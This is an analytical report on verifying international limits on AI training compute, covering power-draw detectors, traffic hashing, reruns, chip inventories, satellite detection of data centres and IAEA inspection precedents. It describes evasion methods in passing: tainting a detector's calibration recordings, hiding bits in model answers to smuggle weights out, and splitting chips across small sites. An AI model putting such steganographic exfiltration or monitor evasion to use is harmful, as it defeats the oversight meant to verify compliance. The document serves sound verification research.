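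The pattern of the current a chip draws reveals more about its use than the total does. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and other work. A statistical model trained only on the declared work, inference and idling, flagged anything that looked different. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

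Earlier researchers had taught software to recognise training instead. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reached 97% accuracy on families of models that were new to their software. According to Kimpson, their detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% when the operator disguised a light form of fine-tuning, although a second test that looked for each update to the model restored it to at least 98%. Kimpson did not try that disguise, but his method requires hidden work to look like one particular declared job, which is harder than not looking like training.

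But the method depends on an honest recording of the declared work, and the operator runs the chip during the recording. Including 90 seconds of training in 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level was enough to stop the detector from catching one kind of hidden training. The detector also raised fewer false alarms on declared work, so nothing seemed wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and later test the detector by running their own training, disguised as well as a cheating operator's would be.

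Scale is a bigger problem. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. The detector was in alarm almost all the time when the chip ran undeclared but ordinary scientific-style calculations. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

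A single power meter for the whole building would avoid thousands of separate alarms. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the repeating pattern of a large training run in a site's total power draw. They tested the method only on simulated data centres, so its error rate in a real one is unknown.

### Limiting and recording traffic

Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates, whereas chips that answer text questions need to send little beyond the text. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to limit training. They would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips that could communicate at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside the pod. A pod of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to perform 10^26 operations by itself. Inspectors could confirm the wiring by sight and watch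 it with cameras, without seeing any code.

Scher and Thiergart considered this limit one of the best options if governments needed verification soon. It now looks weaker than their other proposals because developers have learned to train models with much less communication between computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. Nobody has shown that these methods can match the largest training runs, but a government trying to evade a treaty might accept a slower run. The limit would also hamper lawful services that handle images or video.

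Inspectors could instead record what enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on every outside connection and computes a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if the data change at all, and nobody can work out the data from it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. When inspectors later pick a hash, the operator must produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random picks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

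The design does not require rivals to trust the same chip. Glass splitters give each side its own copy of the light signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, and neither can choose the result.

The device makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it does not prevent the work itself. The largest remaining leak is the answers that AI models send to customers. An operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or piece of a word) by choosing between answers that inspectors would accept as equally correct. On a cluster of 200,000 busy chips, that adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the device in software but have not built it.

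### Records, reruns and counters

The most direct way for inspectors to test a declared job is to rerun part of it. During training, a developer saves snapshots of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. Inspectors choose an interval, retrain the model from the earlier snapshot on the recorded data and check that the result matches the later snapshot. For inference, they run the declared model on a recorded question and compare its answer with the recorded one.

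Reruns used to give slightly different results because computers round numbers, and the order in which chips add them can vary. The 0.1 hidden bits come from the small differences that inspectors therefore had to tolerate. This problem is becoming less serious. Inference is already exactly repeatable if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same, according to Cankaya and colleagues, and in April 2026 DeepSeek released software that makes its leading model's calculations repeatable with little apparent loss of speed. The developer would still have to record the hardware, software and grouping of requests for every job that inspectors might pick.

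A rerun shows that a declared job took place, but not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors also need to know how much time or energy was left over. This is why reruns and power meters work better together, and why access to reruns greatly lowered the limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated.

A counter on the chip would give the total directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as weak evidence against a cheat because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and software can access them. One proposed replacement would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip to deduct operations from a licensed allowance. Together the blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but nobody has made such a chip or tested the design against physical attack.

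Scher and Thiergart prefer to start with a separate security processor, locked in a tamper-proof box with an existing AI chip. The processor could record what the chip does, and the box could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. The processor could be simpler and slower than the AI chip, which would make it easier for both sides to examine. This approach would still require temporary access to every monitored chip.

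### Three plans and their timetables

Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each complete layer is meant to verify an agreement by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concentrates on a scheme with two main parts. Special-purpose devices in the network would record hashes of a data centre's work, and a neutral data centre, which the parties build and guard together, would check the underlying data.

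| Plan | What it needs | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Registry, visits, cameras and monitored doors | Under one or two years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Security processor boxed with existing chips | One to two years to develop, about another year to install |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Little preparation, but uncertain effectiveness |
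| Baker and colleagues | Chip features, network taps and sensors | No date; depends on solving listed research problems |
| Harack and colleagues | Special-purpose network devices | Possibly several months of focused work |
| Harack and colleagues | Complete scheme with a neutral data centre | A few years of serious effort |

These timetables start when governments decide to fund the work, which they have not yet done. Scher and Thiergart published their estimate for the boxed processor two years ago, and as of April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found no fabricated version.

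Researchers disagree mainly about where to put the trusted equipment. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Harack and colleagues doubt that rivals would ever trust new on-chip features, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A network device can be made with older manufacturing methods, and two governments could supervise its production together. The argument for network devices is persuasive for the next few years, since devices outside the chip can also cover the millions of chips already in use.

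The neutral data centre is harder to replace. Baker and colleagues' plan also requires small trusted clusters to analyse data from sensors and taps, and Scher and Thiergart's requires one for reruns. The centre's location also matters, because the host country could seize it if the agreement collapsed. A small pilot centre would do more to test all three plans than another chip design.

### Ready for whom?

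Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. A government regulating its own companies can rely on cloud billing records and customer checks, which already exist. Ansari lists six core mechanisms for a treaty. Two are site inspections, which could start now, and supply-chain controls, which governments already carry out in part. The other four still need research: on-chip metering, proof of training, boxed security processors and hardware off-switches.

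The gap has narrowed a little since April, mostly through methods that work outside the chip. At the time, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether software could identify training when an operator tried to disguise it, or published a false-alarm rate for power monitoring. Experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson have since begun to do both, though only on a small scale. Ansari also argues that equipment does not have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. This approach suits physical inspection and lowers the standard for new hardware.

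The obstacle to using the simplest tool can be legal rather than technical. Krawec matched 24 IAEA verification tools to possible equivalents for AI and examined three in detail. A public database of news, research papers and company announcements scored high on feasibility because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reports by AI developers scored in the middle. Compulsory hardware inventories scored low because no central body has the power to demand them.

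That low score applies to an international scheme. BIS already requires some foreign data centres to provide such logs, and exporting states could extend that requirement through licences before an international body existed. Krawec suggests keeping the reports confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations, which would make companies more willing to file them.

### Inspecting a commercial site

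Unlike a nuclear plant, which usually has one operator doing one kind of work, a cloud data centre has many tenants whose jobs change by the hour. Kimpson's detector would need a recording of every kind of declared work, and he tested it with a single small model. Billing records are the practical starting point, since they show which chips each customer used and for how long. Cloud companies use them every day, but nobody has tested how reliable they are when a customer wants to deceive a regulator. A customer can also split a job between providers. Ansari cites a model that divides the training of BLOOM, an open language model, into 58 smaller jobs. Providers would have to compare records to notice the split, which they have commercial reasons not to do.

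The hashes and the neutral data centre are meant to protect *customers' secrets*. Under the plan of Harack and colleagues, inspectors would learn whether a job complied with the rules but would not see the code, the model or the customer's data. Managed access serves a similar purpose at chemical plants. Nvidia already sells part of the technology. Its H100 chip offers "confidential computing", which hides a customer's data from the machine's owner. Nvidia designed this feature to protect cloud customers, and it does not protect the chip against physical attack. Governments have not yet built a neutral data centre to test the whole scheme.

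Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, need even stronger protection because a thief who copies them has the model. This protection conflicts with the use of the inspectors' instruments. Kimpson and colleagues note that researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic fields around a GPU, so a sensor that reveals hidden training might also reveal how a company builds its models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting models from nation-state attackers, calls for racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Inspectors could not get useful readings from an antenna outside such a rack.

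Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the sensors and limit what they can record. The raw readings could go to the neutral data centre, so that inspectors receive only the verdict. Tests so far have measured how well sensors detect cheating. Researchers also need to measure how much confidential information a sensor good enough for verification would reveal.

Routine repairs would cause few errors in the chip inventory. If staff replaced 0.45% of GPUs a year, the rate at the American computing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite, and each replacement took two weeks to reach the inventory, about 0.02% of entries would be wrong at any moment, and 60 random checks would have a 1% chance of finding one. Upgrades would disrupt the inventory more, because an operator may replace thousands of chips in a few weeks. Inspectors could record chips as they pass through monitored doors and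 require the operator to keep broken ones until the next visit. The door checks have a precedent in arms control, but not yet in data centres.

Faults can also hide cheating. Based on Meta's experience training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. An operator could fake some of these and use their timing to send secret information, but at the normal failure rate this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, which is enough for a short message but far too little for a model.

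Military and intelligence customers may refuse foreign inspectors even if the inspectors receive only hashes. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI data centres away from other secret facilities, so that inspecting one does not expose the other. They also propose a data centre built into shipping containers for users who must hide where they compute. Inspectors would examine and secure it, and the military would then move it, with monitoring equipment inside, to an undisclosed place. They list this as a subject for research, and nobody has shown that the monitoring would survive months in the hands of a government that wanted to defeat it. If a state rejected both arrangements and asked for an exemption, its rivals would have to decide how many unexamined chips they could tolerate.

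## How many chips could stay outside the regime?

By the middle of 2026, chip designers had sold AI chips with the computing power of more than 30 million H100s, and no general registry recorded where they went. Public estimates link nearly four-fifths of the stock at the end of 2025 to a named owner, but only about 15% of it to a specific building. A first declaration could omit perhaps a million H100-equivalents without contradicting the public figures. If those chips could all work together, they could repeat the largest training run for which there is a public compute estimate in about two weeks.

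### Old chips and new ones

To tell whether chips are missing, verifiers need to know how many existed when the regime began. A regime that began in 2027 would have to account for chips that owners bought in 2022 and have since resold, moved, stored or thrown away. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifiers' work into stopping misuse at monitored sites, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding undeclared chips.

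Koopmanschap and Barten expect existing proposals to be technically sufficient for monitored sites and new chips, because each has a last resort. Inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make the chips. Inspectors could not cut the power to a data centre they had not found, yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare concentrate more on monitored sites than on hidden ones.

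### Twenty million of what?

Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from Epoch AI, give a world total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips". Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to named companies. Of the rest, Chinese customers, counted as one group, hold 1.12 million, and other owners hold 3.36 million.

The world and Chinese totals are measured in H100-equivalents, so they are not counts of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts the Chinese total at 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, makes the common mistake of reporting "about 20 million AI chips".

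An inspector has to find physical chips, and their number differs from the number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3 and many older chips count as less than one. Head Topics' *HPC Market Sees 19.9% Spending Rise as Dell Surpasses HPE* gives a rough physical count of 18 to 20 million general-purpose GPUs and 13 to 17 million custom AI chips.

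The total is also out of date. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* implies sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the first half of 2026 added nearly 13 million, for a total of about 33 million. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the cumulative total grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and that rate gives about 31 million by mid-2026. If the growth has continued, the total will pass 50 million by the end of the year, and each month without a registry now adds nearly 4 million H100-equivalents to the opening inventory.

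### An owner is not an address

Epoch AI says it uses Nvidia's revenue, analysts' reports and the buyers' capital spending to estimate how many chips each company bought. It does not trace chips by serial number, so its estimates can show that Microsoft bought about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2025, but not which of those products are in Ireland.

The owner may not be the user either. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than to the AI developer that uses them. It also counts a chip as sold when the designer delivers it to the immediate customer, which may be a server builder. Epoch AI assumes a one-quarter delay between sale and use, and estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 million were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, and a hidden chip could pass for one of these.

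Probably no one is trying to hide most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "other" group. Their owners include CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, along with dozens of smaller ones, government-backed projects, national laboratories and ordinary companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this stock, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That figure is a judgement, since nobody has done the tracing.

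Customs records can locate chips by country. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced advanced AI chips from Taiwan, where almost all of them are packaged. Epoch AI found that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. China had about 10% of that power but 18% of the chips, because its chips are weaker on average.

Epoch AI's ownership estimate gives Chinese companies just over 5%. On a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the gap between the two estimates is about a million. This is not a count of hidden chips, because the methods and dates differ and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, but it gives some idea of how large an omission could go undetected in the public data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the error on most of its estimates at about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If that applies to the Chinese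 total, the true figure could be from 750,000 to 1.7 million, and an outsider would not notice if a declaration left out 200,000.

The same percentage error hides more computing power when a country has more chips. If the United States has 72% of about 32 million H100-equivalents, leaving 5% of its share undeclared would hide roughly as much computing power as Chinese companies had bought through official channels by the end of 2025. China would therefore need the United States to declare a larger percentage of its chips than the United States would need China to declare.

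### What gives a data centre away

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which requires cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have so much cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this sign disappears as sites shrink.

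| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial buildings |

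The 10 MW limit is based on one open project, an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be lower. Intelligence agencies may also have better images and methods. The conversion to chips is rough too. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of 1,100 MW and holds about 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold only about 6,400.

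*Electricity records* can reveal a load that stays steady through the night. But crypto mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories have steady loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The utility also has to hand over its records, and an owner with its own generators would not appear in them. The method works best as a second check on a building that already looks unusual in overhead images.

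Epoch AI used permits and company documents to find the buildings that house about 15% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, and confirmed details with satellite images. It looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, so a government with access to tax, land and utility records should find more.

Sales and customs records can help investigators find missing chips because two parties record the same shipment. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Investigators can use a mismatch like this to decide which trade route to examine, but not to locate the warehouses where chips may be held.

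*Whistleblowers* could reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. Baker and colleagues make whistleblower programmes one of their six layers of verification and treat satellite images only as a supplement. The success of these programmes depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87% with 200 insiders and 18% with 20. A small site is therefore harder to detect through its staff, as well as in satellite images.

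All these estimates become less reliable if the owner is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from underground cooling equipment, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion.

### How long would the hidden chips take?

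Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The table shows how long hidden H100s would take to repeat that run, or to perform smaller ones, if they ran at 40% of their peak speed (4 × 10^14 operations per second each). Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals with training limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and the table includes 10^24 because it is the strictest of these.

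| Hidden H100s working together | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 2 weeks |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 145 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 40 years |

A million H100s could not plausibly be hidden in one building, because the site would be larger than New Carlisle and draw more than a gigawatt. Even 100,000 H100s made xAI's Colossus the largest site in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A more realistic danger is one hidden site near the detection limit, with about 10,000 H100s. It would take about four years to match the computing used to train Grok 4, and by then its model would be far behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If that trend has held since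 Grok 4, a leading training run in mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, which would take the hidden site about 20 years.

A hidden stock of this size therefore threatens a fixed compute limit much more than it threatens the lead of the largest developers. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a cheater with 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed it within a month, in a building with cooling equipment like a hotel's.

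### Does detection fail first?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute threshold for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes impossible before the other verification tasks do. They think a lower threshold does not in itself weaken monitoring at a monitored site, because inspectors there watch each chip individually. Tracking new chips from the factory also works the same way at any threshold, although a thief would need to steal fewer of them. Secret chip factories might eventually become practical, but they would still be larger than the data centres inspectors would have to find at the same threshold.

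They are probably right about the order, but they understate how much the other tasks depend on the threshold. The power-based checks tested by Kimpson and colleagues could miss hidden work that uses 5.9% of a site's capacity, even under the tightest restrictions. At a site with 100,000 H100s running at full speed, that share could perform 10^24 operations in two days. Lowering the threshold also makes missing chips harder to detect. If enough chips were missing from a national stock of one million H100s to break a limit of 10^26 operations in 100 days, about 260 random checks would probably expose the gap. With a limit of 10^24, as few as 116 missing H100s would be enough, and inspectors would need about 26,000 checks to have the same chance of detecting them.

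Monitoring known sites becomes more expensive roughly in proportion as the threshold falls, and inspectors can respond with more checks or better meters. Detection from outside gets worse more suddenly, once a data centre starts to look like any other building, and more satellite images would not help much.

### Many small sites

The detection limit applies to one building, but a cheater may not need to keep all its chips in one. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and they expect a government breaking a treaty to try this. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in 145 days if the distance between the sites did not slow training. Each site would draw between 5 and 8 MW, below the level at which satellites have proved reliable.

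The distance does slow training, and the models trained with methods that reduce this slowdown have been much smaller than the leading ones. The traffic volume would not necessarily reveal the sites. Suppose a site sends two bytes for each parameter of a model with 10 billion parameters once every 38 minutes, the interval that one start-up achieved. That averages about 70 megabits a second, which many home connections can carry. A model 100 times larger would need 7 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a business that handles a lot of data.

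Splitting up the chips also creates risks for the cheat. Twenty sites that train together have to communicate regularly, whereas a single hidden cluster can stay offline. Intelligence agencies that find one site can look for the places it contacts. Each site also needs its own lease, power supply and staff. If every site had an independent 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance that at least one would be discovered within a year would be 88%. Distributed training is therefore more useful to a government that can control its own utilities, telephone companies and newspapers than to a company hiding from its government.

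A regime that looks only for large data centres would miss this arrangement. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips through the supply chain instead of trying to detect secret sites, and that they may have to monitor quite small data centres. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten include sets the monitoring threshold at 16 H100s, which by themselves would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

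### Waiting for old chips to wear out

If every new chip enters a monitored site, the hidden stock can only shrink. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so most chips hidden at the start of 2027 would be gone by 2033. The hidden share of the world's stock would fall even faster. A million H100-equivalents would be about 2% of that stock at the end of 2026. If the total then doubled every year, they would be about 0.2% three years later.

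But chips often leave service because newer ones are cheaper to run, and a cheat who cannot buy newer chips has no reason to retire the old ones. At the American computing centre that replaced 0.45% of its GPUs a year because of faults, 97% would still be working after six years at that rate. Older chips also remain valuable in the open market. *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (Observer, 2026) reports that customers renewing long rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice the original price. Such prices give honest owners a reason to keep old chips running, which would also help a cheat explain why it still had some.

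Better algorithms can make up for the lost chips. If each year they halve the operations needed for a given ability, a hidden stock that loses three-quarters of its chips in three years could still do twice as much as it could at the start. Waiting for hidden chips to fail would solve the problem only if the agreement also slowed research on more efficient training, or if the chips failed much faster than that computing centre's record suggests.

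### Rebuilding the books

Inspectors can also work forward from production records and see what is missing. The IAEA did this in South Africa, whose pilot enrichment plant had made highly enriched uranium for bombs between 1978 and 1990, outside international safeguards. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but its government did not reveal in its first declaration of nuclear material that it had once had bombs. The IAEA had to judge whether the plant could have made more uranium than South Africa declared.

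The physics of enrichment gave inspectors a way to check. Uranium-235 that enters a plant has to end up somewhere:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted leftovers + losses

The first balances did not add up, so inspectors went back through the plant's daily operating records. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme, and that September the IAEA reported that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. The work had taken about two years, even though it concerned one plant with one owner, and the government had given up its weapons and wanted the inspectors to believe it.

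A similar balance for chips would be

chips made = chips found + chips destroyed + chips missing

The number of chips produced should be easier to establish than the amount of enriched uranium South Africa had produced. TSMC packages most of the advanced AI chips, and its records count individual items, so using them would remove most of the error in estimates based on revenue. Inspectors could check this count independently against sales records from the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, since each type of chip uses a known amount of memory. For Chinese-made chips, they would need the same kinds of records from SMIC, Huawei and CXMT.

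The right side would be much harder. Thousands of owners hold the chips, and chips leave behind nothing comparable to depleted uranium for inspectors to measure. An owner who threw away a broken server in 2024 may have no proof, and a cheat could claim to have thrown away a server that still works. If inspectors could not account for 1% of the mid-2026 stock, more than 300,000 H100-equivalents would remain unresolved. That would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training in under seven weeks if someone held them all and could use them together. Before agreeing on a treaty, governments could begin to reduce that uncertainty by requiring owners to record serial numbers and keep proof of every chip they scrap.

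## What powers could international inspectors have?

International inspectors have only the powers that governments give them. No general rule of international law lets an outside body enter a country to look for violations, so inspectors need the state's consent, which states usually give in a treaty. A government that has consented can pass laws requiring private companies to open their data centres to inspectors. If the government later refuses access, inspectors can report the refusal but cannot force their way in. The United States and China can each veto any penalty at the UN Security Council.

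### Consent comes first

The IAEA's founding statute gives its inspectors broad powers, but only in states that have accepted IAEA safeguards or asked for the agency's help with a project. According to the text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material, and to anyone whose job involves it.

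Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must also consent to safeguards in a separate agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* quotes the treaty's requirement that this agreement is "to be negotiated and concluded" with the agency. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, three of these countries still had no agreement in force at the end of 2024, and the IAEA could draw no conclusions about them.

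The Security Council can order inspections whether or not a state wants them, as it did in Iraq after the Gulf War, but only if no permanent member vetoes the order. A buyer can also agree to inspections in a contract with its supplier. The contract binds the buyer but not its government, which can still refuse the inspectors visas.

### The IAEA's ladder of access

States have given the IAEA very different amounts of access. The numbers in the table are IAEA figures for September 2022.

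| Arrangement | States | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific agreement | 3: India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the material, facilities and other items that the agreement names |
| Comprehensive agreement | 181 | All nuclear material in peaceful use, mainly through visits to declared places |
| Special inspection | Available under comprehensive agreements | Further places or information, if the IAEA finds the state's explanations inadequate |
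| Additional Protocol | 141 | The whole fuel cycle, including some places that hold no nuclear material |
| Voluntary offer | 5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Civilian facilities that the state offers and the IAEA selects |

An item-specific agreement suits a supplier that wants to track one sale. Such an agreement for chips might cover 10,000 Nvidia chips in a named data centre, but inspectors would have no right to ask about the Huawei chips next door.

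The IAEA's model text for comprehensive agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), applies to private owners because it covers all nuclear material within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction" or under its control anywhere. The same wording would work for privately owned chips.

The Additional Protocol came after the IAEA had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The agency could make some improvements under its existing agreements, but others "required additional legal authority", according to an IAEA booklet. Under the protocol, inspectors can visit uranium mines, research sites and workshops that make centrifuge parts. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The IAEA decides when to request this access, so no other government has to make an accusation first.

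According to the IAEA, a state with a comprehensive agreement that signs the protocol must accept all of it, while states without such an agreement may choose which measures to accept. The agency can conclude less about states without the protocol. For 31 of them, it could conclude at the end of 2024 that their declared material was in peaceful use, but not whether they had anything undeclared, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

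The voluntary safeguards offers made by the five nuclear-weapon states are the most awkward precedent for AI, because two of those states, the United States and China, have most of the world's AI chips. The United States had no obligation to accept safeguards, but did so to show other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* confirms that the agency can choose only from the facilities each of the five states offers. Neither the United States nor China has ever let the IAEA check everything nuclear on its territory, so a treaty covering all their AI chips would go well beyond the nuclear inspections they have accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent, since both countries accept the same industrial inspections as every other member.

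### North Korea's refusal

In 1992, samples taken by the IAEA cast doubt on North Korea's plutonium declaration. The agency then asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which might have shown how much plutonium the country had separated. North Korea refused because the buildings were military, according to a United Nations account. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, which North Korea also rejected.

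The agency's Board of Governors backed Blix on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and, as the IAEA's statute requires, reported the breach to the Security Council and the General Assembly. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to urge North Korea to comply, but it imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but the inspectors never got into the two sites. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

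The special inspection did work as an alarm. Within 51 days of Blix's request, a dispute about laboratory samples had led to a formal finding against a government. That is quick for diplomacy, but in the same time 100,000 hidden H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

Once inspectors report a violation, the response depends on the Security Council's five permanent members. In 2011 the IAEA's Board referred Syria to the Council for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action. If inspectors reported the United States or China for refusing access to a data centre, the accused government could veto the Council's response.

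### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a stronger power on paper. Any member can demand an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The accused state has no vote and no right to refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter. It can use managed access to limit what they see.

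No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that this is because states do not accuse a violator that a great power protects. That explanation fits Syria, which Russia protected, but there are other reasons. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. Governments have also had less confrontational options. After the Salisbury poisoning, for example, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples instead of demanding to inspect a Russian laboratory.

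Five days' warning of an inspection would also do more harm in a data centre than in a chemical plant, where chemical traces remain. The operator could stop a forbidden training run, delete the records and switch every chip to permitted work before the inspectors arrived.

### Could an alarm replace an accusation?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, which contain 99 compliance mechanisms. In bilateral treaties, the two sides inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% of the mechanisms used inspectors from an international institution. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The case for an international inspectorate is reasonable, but more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use one.

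A June 2026 proposal would create a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty. The organisation would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud activity. Its inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities and follow up on anomalies elsewhere. Some computing anomalies would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

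Automatic triggers for inspections would need a very low rate of false alarms. If a country had 1,000 monitored data centres and each gave one false alarm every ten years, inspectors would make 100 unnecessary visits a year. Kimpson's chip-level detector gave false alarms far more often than that on a single chip, so triggers would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

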